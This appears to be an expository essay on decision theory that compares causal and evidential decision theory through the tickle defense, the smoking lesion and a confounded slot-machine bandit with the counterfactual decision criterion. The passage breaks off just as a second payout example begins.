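# Conditioning on one's own inclination and the tickle defense in decision theory

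## Acts, hidden causes and inclinations: the quantities at issue

Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its two main versions, causal and evidential decision theory, usually recommend the same option. They can disagree when a hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome, because the choice is then evidence of that factor but does not change it. An agent in that position may notice which way it is inclined before it acts, and the inclination is also evidence of the hidden factor. Since the early 1980s, philosophers have argued over whether this self-knowledge removes the conflict between the two theories. The argument that it does is called the tickle defense. Researchers in causal inference and machine learning have studied the same situation by asking whether a learner can get more reward by considering what it was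 about to do.

### A clinic with a hidden cause

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example of a hidden cause. A clinic offers two treatments, 0 and 1, for a chronic disease. Each patient has an age score U, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physicians prescribe treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if U is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, the cutoff is lower by an amount that Park and Lee leave open; this report uses 0.1, so a patient recovers only if U is below 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore at least as good as treatment 1 for every patient. But treatment 1 looks better in the clinic's records, because 37.5% of the patients on it recover, while the patients on treatment 0 are all too old to recover.

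This becomes a problem about self-observation if the physician consults by telephone and never learns the patient's age. The patient's voice gives the physician a hunch in favor of one treatment, but the physician has no idea where the hunch comes from. Physicians have so far always followed their hunches, so the records look the same as before. The physician's inclination (or intent), I, is the option the physician would take without deliberating further. A is the act itself, and Y is the outcome, with 1 for recovery and 0 for none. Then U affects both I and Y, I affects A, and A may affect Y. U is a confounder, and the physician cannot change it.

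### Two ways to value an act

Sort the patients into two states, younger (U below 0.8) and senior. The chance of recovery depends on the state and the treatment:

| | Younger patient (S1) | Senior patient (S2) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.375 | 0 |

Write u(a, S) for the value of doing a in state S, which here is just the chance of recovery. The two theories differ only in the probabilities they put in front of these values, as Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, makes plain by setting the formulas side by side:

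Evidential value of a = P(S1 | a) · u(a, S1) + P(S2 | a) · u(a, S2)

Causal value of a = P(S1) · u(a, S1) + P(S2) · u(a, S2)

The evidential value of an act a is the expected outcome given that the agent does a, written E[Y | A=a]. A physician who has not yet noticed any hunch, and who regards the coming prescription as one more entry in the clinic's records, is certain that the patient is younger given treatment 1 and senior given treatment 0. The evidential values are therefore 0.375 for treatment 1 and 0 for treatment 0, so evidential decision theory recommends treatment 1. Causal value is calculated with the same probability of a younger patient, 0.8, for both treatments. The causal values are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 for treatment 1, so causal decision theory recommends treatment 0.

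The causal formula goes wrong if the states themselves depend on the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she will pass the exam and equally wasted if she will not. She mistakenly treats passing as a fixed state, when studying makes it more likely. In 1981 David Lewis dealt with this by taking the states to be *dependency hypotheses*, each of which fully specifies how everything the agent cares about depends, or fails to depend, on what the agent now does. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, a dependency hypothesis in the simplest cases amounts to a list of conditionals, one for each act, about what would happen if the agent chose it. (Lewis's own conditionals concern the chances of outcomes, to allow for an indeterministic world.) With two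 treatments and two outcomes there are four hypotheses: the patient would recover on either treatment, only on treatment 0, only on treatment 1, or on neither. In the clinic they have probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.6. The causal value of treatment 0 is the total probability of the hypotheses on which it works, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, as found above.

Causal decision theory uses the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, at the moment of choice, whatever evidence they rest on. That evidence may include a laboratory report or the agent's awareness of their own leaning. The theory rules out only shifting the credences on the supposition of the act being evaluated. So a physician who notices a hunch toward treatment 1, and who knows how hunches have correlated with age in the past, should first revise the four credences to 0.375, 0.125, 0 and 0.5. The causal values then rise to 0.5 for treatment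 0 and 0.375 for treatment 1. Much of the confusion about whether causal reasoners can use their inclinations comes from overlooking this revision.

### Interventions and potential outcomes

In causal inference, an intervention, written do(a), replaces whatever process normally settles the act with the fixed value a and leaves every other mechanism in place. The *do-value* of a is E[Y | do(a)], the average outcome if everyone had to take a regardless of their inclination. An experimenter estimates it by assigning treatments at random. In the clinic, the do-value is 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1, which reverses the ranking in the records.

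These do-values equal the causal values from before the physician noticed a hunch, but the two notions differ. A do-value, as the term is used here, is a fact about a population, while a causal value depends on what one agent believes about the case at hand. In the clinic the two agree as long as the physician knows nothing beyond the population figures. After the hunch, the causal values are 0.5 and 0.375, while the do-values are still 0.4 and 0.3. The earlier match makes it easy to treat the two notions as one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), for example, formalizes causal decision theory as an intervention on a causal graph. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) keeps them apart by adding to the causal model a separate variable for the agent's subjective picture of it.

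For finer questions one needs the *potential outcome* Y_a, the outcome a particular individual would have under do(a). A patient with an age score of 0.35 has Y_0 = 1 and Y_1 = 0. Nobody ever observes both, since the patient gets only one treatment. Averages of potential outcomes can still be within reach, including averages over people who in fact did something else. The best known is the *effect of treatment on the treated*. For those who took a treatment, it is the average difference between their outcome with it and their outcome without it:

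E[Y_1 − Y_0 | A=1] = E[Y_1 | A=1] − E[Y_0 | A=1]

The first term on the right comes straight from the records, because the potential outcome under the treatment a person actually received is simply the outcome that person had (statisticians call this consistency). The second term is counterfactual. Salazar (2020), in *Causality*, shows how to get it when there are only two treatments. Split the experimental average by what people would have taken on their own:

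E[Y_0] = E[Y_0 | A=0] · P(A=0) + E[Y_0 | A=1] · P(A=1)

In the clinic example, the left side of the equation is 0.4, from an experiment, and the first product is 0 × 0.2, from the records. This leaves 0.4 = E[Y_0 | A=1] × 0.8, so half the patients who got treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0. The effect of treatment 1 on those who received it is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, a drop of 12.5 percentage points in their recovery rate. The calculation requires no information about patients' ages. With three or more treatments, the equation has too many unknowns, and the investigator needs further assumptions about the causal structure.

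Salazar gives the example of Joe, a teenager who smokes and wonders whether to regret it. In the made-up data, 15% of smokers and about 90% of nonsmokers develop lung cancer, which seems to favor smoking. But a genotype that affects both smoking and cancer confounds the comparison. Had people like Joe never started, their risk would have been 10.25%, so smoking raised it by 4.75 percentage points and Joe has something to regret. Philosophers use "regret" much as Joe does, to mean wishing one had chosen otherwise. In research on bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, regret is the reward a learner has lost compared with the best available rule. When *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes "linear regret" to an algorithm, the term means that this lost reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

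The physician with a hunch faces the same counterfactual before acting that Joe faces after his choice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) therefore distinguishes the intended action from the realized one and evaluates each possible act among agents who share an intention. The expected outcome of an act among those agents is its *intent-conditioned value*, E[Y_a | I=i], which is defined even for acts they were not inclined to take. The regret decision criterion picks the act with the highest intent-conditioned value. Since physicians in the clinic have always followed their hunches, a record of treatment 1 is also a record of a hunch toward treatment 1, so the numbers are already available. For I=1, the intent-conditioned values are 0.5 for treatment 0 and 0.375 for treatment 1. For I=0, both are zero because those patients do not recover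 under either treatment.

The do-value is the average of these values over the inclinations found in the population:

E[Y | do(a)] = E[Y_a | I=0] · P(I=0) + E[Y_a | I=1] · P(I=1)

The do-value again follows from the law of total probability, since forcing the act changes neither U nor the share of physicians who would have leaned each way. For treatment 0 the sum is 0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for treatment 1 it is 0 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. No group in this clinic does better on treatment 1, but in general the treatment with the better average can be worse for some group. A manager who must set one rule for all patients can use the do-value, but a physician who has noticed a hunch knows which group the patient belongs to, and the do-value doesn't take that into account.

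### Urge, inclination, decision and act

So far, the hunch has stood for everything that happens in the physician's mind before the prescription, which is too coarse for most of the disputed cases. An *urge* is a felt pull, such as unease at the thought of treatment 1 for a patient with a frail voice. A physician who habitually follows a protocol may feel the urge and still have no tendency to act on it. The *inclination* is the option the physician would choose if deliberation stopped now, and it can change as deliberation goes on. A *decision* is the settled conclusion of deliberation. The *act* is what then happens, and it can differ from the decision, as when a hand slips and ticks the wrong box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce argues that an agent may regard its decision as the cause of its act. The difference between decision and act matters for ratifiability,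 the test of whether an option still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it.

A hidden cause can have an effect at any of these points. If the patient's age produces an urge that the physician always ignores, only the urge, not the act, is evidence about age. If age also affects how readily the physician overrides a hunch, the final decision gives evidence about age beyond what the first inclination gives.

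### Screening off

The general notion behind these remarks is *screening off*. A fact T screens off A from U when, for someone who already knows T, learning A changes nothing about the probability of U:

P(U | T, A) = P(U | T)

Let T be the inclination I. By Bayes' theorem, the equation holds exactly when U makes no further difference to the act among agents with the same inclination, or P(A | I, U) = P(A | I). This is true of a physician who departs from the hunch because of a coin toss or because of reasoning that age does not influence. In either case, averaging over the patients for whom the physician had hunch i and did a gives E[Y | A=a, I=i] = E[Y_a | I=i]. The evidential value, when also conditioned on the inclination, therefore equals the intent-conditioned value. When the hunch is toward treatment 1, this value is 0.5 for treatment 0 and 0.375 for treatment 1, so the evidential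 recommendation changes from treatment 1 to treatment 0.

The condition can fail. Suppose that physicians with a hunch toward treatment 1 override it exactly when the patient's age score is 0.4 or more, again without knowing why. Every patient whose physician overrides the hunch is too old to recover. Patients whose physician follows it have scores below 0.4, and three quarters of them recover. Given the hunch, the evidential value is 0.75 for treatment 1 and 0 for treatment 0. The intent-conditioned values are still 0.375 and 0.5, as are the causal values for a physician who has taken the hunch into account. The two theories still differ when the physician knows the inclination, because whether the physician overrides it is further evidence about the patient's age.

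P(U | I, A) is ordinarily undefined if the agent assigns zero probability to acting against its inclination, and the clinic's records contain no case of someone doing so. Isaac Levi went further and denied that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. Joyce replied that they can sensibly do so, although willingness to bet would measure these probabilities poorly, and that causal decision theory doesn't require them. Evidential decision theory does, because its formula divides by the probability of the act. An evidential reasoner can therefore learn from its own inclination only if Joyce is right that deliberators can assign these probabilities, and only if it assigns some probability to acting against that inclination.

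In the clinic, much depends on how the hidden cause influences the act and how much of that process the agent can observe in itself. Do the causal and evidential rules still disagree once an agent knows its inclination, and is the intent-conditioned rule the same as either of them?

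## The smoking lesion: an urge that carries the evidence

Philosophers have tested the tickle defense mainly on a case called the smoking lesion. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smokers get lung cancer far more often than abstainers, but that smoking is harmless. In her view, a lesion makes some people smoke and separately gives them cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than abstainers, and the same holds among people without it. Susan mildly enjoys smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher once proposed such a common cause for actual smokers. The philosopher Reuben Stern calls his version of the case Big Tobacco's Dream, because the industry once hoped it was true.

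### Why evidential reasoning seems to forbid smoking

Under causal decision theory, Susan should smoke, because her choice cannot change whether she has the lesion and she would rather smoke either way. Under evidential decision theory, it seems she should abstain, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion and therefore of cancer. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, reports that almost everyone regards this as bad advice. That makes the case more useful to causal theorists than Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about how the agent should choose between boxes that a predictor has already filled.

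David Lewis called this fault a policy of "managing the news". Susan gives up a pleasure to receive a good sign, although the sign does nothing to prevent the disease. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think Lewis was right about evidential theory, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it because some rival theories lead to the same choice there.

*Egan and Agents* offers a more detailed diagnosis, which carries over to Susan. If she has the lesion, she has it whether or not she smokes, yet her evidential calculation rates abstaining higher because it is evidence that she lacks the lesion. If she doesn't have the lesion, the calculation still rates smoking lower because it is evidence that she does. So in both cases she ranks the options by a difference between them that she knows does not exist.

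An evidentialist need not accept this diagnosis. It is a form of dominance reasoning, which favors an option that does better in every possible state of the world. According to Weirich's (2015) review of Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed allows such reasoning only when the options are not evidence about the states. Causal theorists allow it whenever the options do not cause the states. Proponents of the tickle defense avoid this dispute by arguing that, for Susan, smoking is not evidence about the lesion.

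### The tickle defense

According to the defense, the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and Susan can tell whether she has that desire. Its presence or absence already gives her the bad or good news about the lesion, so her choice to smoke or abstain adds no further evidence.

Brian Skyrms discussed this line of thought in his book *Causal Necessity* (1980), and Ellery Eells based a defense of evidential theory on it in his 1980 dissertation and a 1982 book. Lewis examined it in 1981 as the "Tickle Defence". The tickle is whatever the agent notices that carries the evidence, which here is the urge to smoke.

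To illustrate the defense with invented numbers, suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the lesion. It gives 90% of its carriers an urge to smoke, and 20% of the other people have the urge for unrelated reasons, so 180 carriers and 160 noncarriers feel it. Of the people with the urge, 80% smoke, as do 10% of those without it. Half of the carriers get cancer, compared with 5% of everyone else.

There are 338 smokers in this population, and 146 of them have the lesion. Of the 662 abstainers, only 54 have it. These shares produce a large difference in cancer rates, which disappears once the population is divided by urge:

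| | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24% | 9% |
| People with the urge | 29% | 29% |
| People without the urge | 6% | 6% |

In this example, the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100. If Susan uses the probabilities in the first row, the evidential value of smoking is 1 − 24.4 = −23.4 and that of abstaining is −8.7, so she should abstain. If she feels the urge and knows it, she should use the second row. Smoking then has a value of 1 − 28.8 = −27.8 and abstaining −28.8, so smoking is better by 1, the value of its pleasure. Causal decision theory gives the same two values for an agent who has taken the urge into account. The urge is bad news because it raises her cancer risk from 14% to 29%, but that risk is now the same whether or not she smokes.

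Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines a tickle as a reliable signal of an underlying state. But the urge need not be very reliable to screen off the lesion from smoking. Nearly half of the people who feel the urge in this example have no lesion, so Susan remains quite unsure whether she has it. Because the lesion influences smoking only through the urge, people with the urge smoke equally often whether or not they have the lesion, and this is enough for screening off.

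### When the urge carries only part of the evidence

Suppose instead that, among people with the urge, 90% of carriers and 60% of noncarriers smoke, and everything else stays the same. Then 162 carriers and 96 noncarriers with the urge smoke, while 18 carriers and 64 noncarriers abstain. About 33% of these smokers and 15% of these abstainers get cancer.

Bayes' theorem explains the difference. Once Susan has noticed the urge, her odds of having the lesion are 180 to 160, or 1.125. Smoking multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while abstaining multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so abstaining is much stronger evidence. In the original example, both multipliers were 1.

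With the new numbers, even if Susan knows all about her urge, the evidential value of smoking is 1 − 33.3 = −32.3, while that of abstaining is −14.9. The causal values are still −27.8 for smoking and −28.8 for abstaining. Among people with the urge, the cancer rates of smokers and abstainers differ by 18 percentage points, more than the 16-point difference in the whole population before the change. So a tickle that captures only part of the lesion's influence may not reconcile the two theories even partially.

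Bas van Fraassen suggested that a lesion might affect smoking other than through desire, by interfering between the decision and the act. Suppose that 60% of the people with the urge decide to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and that three quarters of the carriers who decide to abstain smoke anyway, while everyone else does what they decided to do. Carriers then smoke 90% of the time and noncarriers 60%, as in the changed example. Smoking is still evidence of the lesion, but deciding to smoke is not, because the cancer rate is 29% both among people who decide to smoke and among those who decide to abstain.

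Ahmed's answer to van Fraassen uses this difference. Ahmed argues that in such a case the agent can choose only whether to try to smoke, not whether she smokes. Trying to smoke isn't bad news, so trying is the right choice under evidential theory. Schwarz finds this argument convincing. It works as long as the lesion doesn't affect the decision itself.

Eells and Elliott Sober defended evidential theory differently, by restricting what a rational agent may believe about slips. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, calls the kind of restriction they need *symmetric fallibility*. Write L for the lesion and R for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The condition requires

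P(smokes, decided to abstain, R, L) = P(abstains, decided to smoke, R, L)

and the same equation for people without the lesion. Slips in one direction must be as common as slips in the other. In the example above, 54 carriers with the urge smoke after deciding to abstain and none abstain after deciding to smoke, so the condition fails badly.

Eells and Sober argue that standards of rational choice don't properly apply to the problem facing an agent who believes in lopsided slips, since the lesion will determine what she does whatever she decides. They add that the standards apply less and less as the slips become more lopsided, so evidential theory goes wrong only to the extent that the standards don't apply. Armendt replies that slips can be lopsided without making the act inevitable. A carrier in the example who decides to abstain still succeeds one time in four, which is reason enough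 to deliberate. Even if the standards did apply by degrees, evidential theory would still give bad advice in problems where they apply to a considerable degree.

A lesion that alters the decision itself is harder to deal with. Suppose carriers with the urge *decide* to smoke 90% of the time and noncarriers with the same urge 60%. Appealing to trying then doesn't help, because trying is also evidence of the lesion. Eells excluded this possibility by assuming that a common cause affects a rational agent's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Khan reports that Eells expected the agent to think her training and genetic makeup influence how she reasons so strongly that the lesion could not change her decision rule. That is reasonable to believe about many causes of smoking, but evidential decision theory doesn't require Susan to believe it about this one.

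### Agents who cannot read their own desires

The defense also assumes that Susan knows what she wants. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) conceded that it succeeds for fully rational agents, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge, but objected that a decision theory should also serve people who are only partly rational. We can fairly ask what someone who cannot tell what she wants should choose, and whether her method of choosing would lead her to that choice.

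A small gap in self-knowledge brings back the conflict. With the original numbers, the lesion acts only through the urge. If Susan's introspection is right nine times in ten and indicates that she has the urge, she should be about 82% confident that she does. Among people with the same introspective evidence, 28% of smokers and 18% of abstainers develop cancer. Smoking remains a bad sign because it is further evidence of the urge. If the pleasure is worth 1 and the disease −100, evidential theory again recommends abstaining. Causal theory gives the right recommendation however accurate her introspection is.

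Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also criticized the tickle defense in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983). By then the defense had two versions. The simple one relies on a felt urge, but an agent might feel nothing. Eells relied instead on a *metatickle*, the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he thought was available whenever a rational agent deliberates. According to the references in Eells's *Causal Decision Theory* (1985), a 1985 collection reprinted the article with a postscript on the metatickle version, along with a reply by Eells. The metatickle version does not need a special sensation, but it makes Lewis's question about self-knowledge more pressing.

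Defenders usually answer Lewis by appealing to idealization. Huttegger says that the inquiry is meant to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that designing rules for people with limited time and insight is a separate project. James Joyce has argued that a fully rational decision must come from a maximally informed state of mind. On this view, an agent who has not yet taken in what her own attitudes reveal is not ready to choose, so her first evidential calculation doesn't count against the theory.

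This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the theories must conflict for ideal deliberators, but a less satisfactory one to Lewis, who asked about deliberators who are not ideal. Causal theory gives the right advice about smoking without this idealization, so anyone who relies on it to defend evidential theory concedes that the two theories differ.

Ahmed, drawing on Paul Horwich, suggests a more direct reason for assuming self-knowledge, which is that an agent who didn't know her own credences and utilities could not apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz thinks this confuses following a rule with calculating by it. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do so reliably without knowing anything about them. Schwarz adds that it is not unrealistic to suppose people have hidden desires, since many popular theories in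 psychology include them.

Ahmed suggests that Susan could find out about her desire by deliberating. As she makes up her mind to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and she learns from this what she wants. Schwarz objects that the information comes either too late or not at all. If she is certain that she will smoke, abstaining no longer has an evidential value. If she is only fairly confident, learning that she does smoke would still be bad news. This is a strong objection to the bare suggestion, but it does not rule out that her choice gradually loses its evidential force as she deliberates. Assessing that possibility would take a model of the process.

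Ahmed has another argument, which requires less self-knowledge. He assumes that evidential theory tells Susan to abstain, that she knows smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that she knows that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. If she then abstains, she learns only one thing about herself, which is that she acts on considerations about news. This shows that she is an evidential reasoner and has no bearing on whether she has the lesion. Abstaining was therefore not good news about the lesion, which contradicts the assumption that she knew smoking would be worse news.

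To test this argument, Schwarz fills in the story so that everyone in it can be rational by evidential standards. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone with the gene therefore smokes, and has good reason to. People without it have at most a weak desire. Susan has a weak desire and no gene, but doesn't know either fact. If she abstains, she can be nearly certain that she lacks the gene, so she should abstain according to evidential theory. But according to causal theory, she should smoke.

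In this story the gene works only through desire, as the tickle defense requires. The defense fails solely because Susan doesn't know how much she wants to smoke. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply to her for the same reason. Smoking would not be worse news for someone with the overwhelming desire, and Susan can't tell whether she has it, so she can't tell whether smoking would be worse news for her. Schwarz is not fully sure that the story is coherent. If it is, it supports Lewis's objection, because Susan's choices are faultless and she lacks only insight into her desires.

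### Treating one's own act as free

Another reply to the smoking lesion, which doesn't rely on urges, holds that a deliberating agent cannot treat her own free act as a sign of what caused it. Ahmed traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In the wording Weirich gives, a rational deliberator must take the acts he is considering to be "evidentially irrelevant to anything then in his past". Susan's lesion was there before she began to deliberate, so on Ramsey's thesis she may not take her smoking as a sign of it while the choice is still open, though her doctor may. If the thesis is true, it also covers the changed example, in which the cancer rates were still 33% and 15% once the urge was known.

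Huw Price developed a similar view with a case from 1991. Doctors discover that a "pre-migrainous state" causes people to eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that chocolate itself doesn't cause migraine. This ought to be good news for a chocolate lover with migraines, whom *Egan and Agents* calls Coco. But Coco should still avoid chocolate according to unaided evidential reasoning, because eating it is a sign that a migraine is coming.

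Price denies that Coco is entitled to the probabilities behind this advice. The statistics describe people whose state led them to eat. Coco is asking what to expect if he eats, or abstains, as a result of his own deliberation, and from that standpoint he treats the act as having no causes beyond his choosing it. An act seen this way can be evidence only of its effects. In 1992 Price concluded that an agent in Newcomb's problem who really believes that the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also believe that they depend on it causally. Evidential and causal decision theory could then never recommend different acts to a deliberating agent.

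It is hard to explain why the evidence should disappear only for the agent. *Egan and Agents* assumes that Coco, on learning that he has abstained, will have reason to think he is not in the pre-migrainous state. If that is right, and he could foresee drawing this conclusion before he chose, the ordinary rules of probability require his earlier conditional credence to match it. A defender of Price has to say either that abstaining gives Coco no evidence about his state, even afterwards, or that conditional credences work differently during deliberation. The first claim is plausible when Coco knows his craving and knows that his state influences his choice only through it, but the tickle defense already covers that case.

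Coco may have no recognizable craving but still notice that he tends toward one option. *Egan and Agents* proposes that he should then evaluate all his options using the credence in the pre-migrainous state that this tendency suggests. It warns that he may waver forever, since each change of mind produces a new tendency and new evidence. He shouldn't waver about chocolate, though, because once he gives that state the same probability whether he eats or not, eating is better by the pleasure of the chocolate, whatever the probability is. An agent risks wavering only where the best act depends on the hidden cause, as in the murder lesion.

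### Acts as interventions

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, make the idea of a free act precise by using the notion of an intervention, which would stop the lesion from influencing whether Susan smokes. They distinguish conditioning on an event, such as Susan's smoking, from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. If Susan feels the urge and conditions on an intervention, her risk of cancer is 29% whether she smokes or abstains, in both the original and the changed example.

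On this account, both parties can use the evidential formula. They disagree about causes, and need not disagree about any principle of rational choice. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern quotes the central claim that causal theorists think an intervention occurs when someone decides, while evidential theorists think otherwise. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock later took up the proposal and extended it with further uses of graphical causal models.

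Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for the proposal. First, there may be no intervention for the agent to condition on. In the technical sense, an intervention requires some influence on the act that is independent of the act's other causes. If the factors behind Susan's choice settle it completely, no such influence exists, but she still has a choice to make. Robots face decisions too, and few people think a robot's decisions are free of ordinary causes. The proposal therefore seems to make decision theory depend on a contested kind of free will.

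Even where influences independent of the lesion exist, they may be the wrong ones for evaluating Susan's choice. Random electrical activity in her muscles could sometimes make her light a cigarette regardless of the lesion. This would technically count as an intervention, although she has no control over it. It would be odd for her to judge smoking by supposing that her muscles had twitched.

Schwarz takes the last problem from Stern and works it out with numbers. Suppose that an agent divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the objective chances. According to the first, an intervention toward smoking has a chance of 0.9 and so does cancer. According to the second, both have a chance of 0.1. On each hypothesis, the intervention and cancer are independent. But conditioning on the intervention raises her credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and so changes the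 probability she gives to cancer:

P(cancer | intervention) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Her unconditional probability of cancer was 0.5, and without the intervention it would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. She is certain that intervening and getting cancer are causally unrelated, yet intervening is strong evidence that she will get cancer. An agent who is unsure which causal model is correct can therefore make the same mistake that the proposal was meant to prevent.

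Stern's remedy is to evaluate the act separately under each causal model, then average the results using the agent's current credences in the models, without letting the act shift those credences. Schwarz points out that this averaging already gives the causal verdict, provided the models are specific enough. Susan would have the lesion and a 50% risk of cancer in one model, and no lesion and a 5% risk in another. In both, smoking is better by the pleasure it brings. She can condition on smoking as an ordinary event and does not need to treat it as an intervention. The result is essentially the causal decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models in the role of dependency hypotheses.

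### What Ahmed claims for the defense

Ahmed defends evidential theory and endorses the tickle defense, but rejects Ramsey's thesis. One of his cases shows why the thesis is hard to hold. Alice believes that her choices are both free and determined by the past. She can take either of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. As Weirich sets out the payoffs, the first bet wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, and the second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Given her beliefs, taking the second bet guarantees that the proposition is true, so she could hardly regard that act as irrelevant to the past.

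Ahmed's case for smoking has two premises. The first is that the undesirable cause, here the lesion, brings about the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires before the decision. The second is that the agent, here Susan, already knows enough about those beliefs and desires that the act gives her no further evidence about them. It follows that neither option is evidence about the cause. Ahmed thinks that realistic medical cases meet both conditions, or come close enough, and that evidential theory therefore permits smoking in them.

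Ahmed uses the defense more narrowly than Eells intended. Eells wanted evidential theory to agree with causal theory in Newcomb's problem as well. Ahmed accepts that the two theories disagree there and sides with evidential theory. For him, the defense removes a supposed counterexample to evidential theory in which nearly everyone shared the causal theorist's intuition. The realistic conflicts he still recognizes are versions of the prisoners' dilemma, where he thinks neither answer is obviously wrong.

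In Ahmed's version, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them to take or leave, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000. Taking the money is better for Alice whatever Bob does. But if she thinks he is likely to choose as she does, her leaving the money is evidence that he will leave his. Under evidential theory, she should leave the $1,000 if she is more than 50.05% confident that their choices will match. If she and Bob are alike only in what they want and believe, knowing her own attitudes may screen off the evidence her choice gives about his, as it does for Susan. The tickle defense does not apply if the resemblance lies instead in how they reason or carry out decisions.

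Schwarz objects to this strategy's reliance on whether cases are realistic. If following evidential theory would be clearly wrong in a coherent case, that is a problem for the theory, however rarely such cases occur. It is easy enough to describe a lesion that makes its carriers more likely to decide to smoke than other people with the same urge. In that case, evidential theory implies that Susan should give up a harmless pleasure, even if she knows exactly how strong her urge is.

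## The rigged slot machines: choosing against one's first inclination

In the smoking lesion, Susan's urge to smoke is evidence about her health, but it never changes what causal decision theory recommends, because she is better off smoking whether or not she has the lesion. An inclination matters more when the best act depends on the hidden cause. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes such a case, in which a gambler at a casino can triple his chance of winning by noticing which machine he is about to play and playing the other one.

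### The greedy casino

The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Its managers have studied their customers and can predict which machine a gambler will choose if they know both whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. A sober gambler goes to M1 when the lights are off and to M2 when they blink, and a drunk gambler does the reverse. Half the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time. The gamblers don't know that either fact influences them.

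State law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. The managers fit the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness and set the chance of winning separately for each combination. Bold figures mark the machine that the gambler leans toward:

| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **0.10** | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
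| M2 | 0.50 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination get the bold figures, which average 0.15 on either machine. A state inspector recruits gamblers from the floor and assigns each a machine at random. Under random assignment, M1's win rate is the average of its whole row, (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and M2's is the same. This meets the legal minimum, so the casino passes the inspection even though it pays its ordinary customers at half that rate.

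Neither the 15% nor the 30% gives anyone a reason to prefer one machine. But take a gambler who is about to play M1. He is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and the two are equally likely. His chances on the two machines are therefore

E[Y_M1 | I=M1] = ½ · 0.10 + ½ · 0.20 = 0.15

E[Y_M2 | I=M1] = ½ · 0.50 + ½ · 0.40 = 0.45

The same calculation for a gambler about to play M2 gives 0.15 for M2 and 0.45 for M1. Going against his inclination therefore wins 45% of the time, whichever machine he leaned toward. He can calculate this without the payout table, using the other two win rates and the same subtraction as for the clinic's two treatments: 0.30 = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · 0.45.

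One reviewer of the paper asked why the gambler couldn't just look at the lights. The story only works if he overlooks both facts, but knowing them would not help him here. The machine he is not inclined to play is better in all four columns, so a fully informed gambler also wins 45% of the time. His inclination narrows the four combinations to two, and the same machine is better in both.

### The regret decision criterion

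From this case Bareinboim and colleagues draw the regret decision criterion: an agent with inclination i should choose the act a with the highest intent-conditioned value, E[Y_a | I=i]. The name comes from regret in the everyday sense. Before pulling the lever, the gambler asks whether players in his position would have done better on the other machine. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim and colleagues rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion and prove that it never does worse than the best rule that ignores inclinations. The reason is short:

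Σ_i P(I=i) · max_a E[Y_a | I=i] ≥ max_a Σ_i P(I=i) · E[Y_a | I=i] = max_a E[Y | do(a)]

The agent may pick a different act for each inclination on the left side, while the right side is the special case where it must pick one act for all of them. The two sides are equal if no hidden cause connects the inclination with the outcomes, or if one act is best for every inclination.

In the greedy casino the two machines tie on observed win rates and again on do-values, so those figures give no advice at all. A second set of payouts, which the 2015 paper calls "paradoxical switching", makes them give opposite advice. The gamblers' habits are as before:

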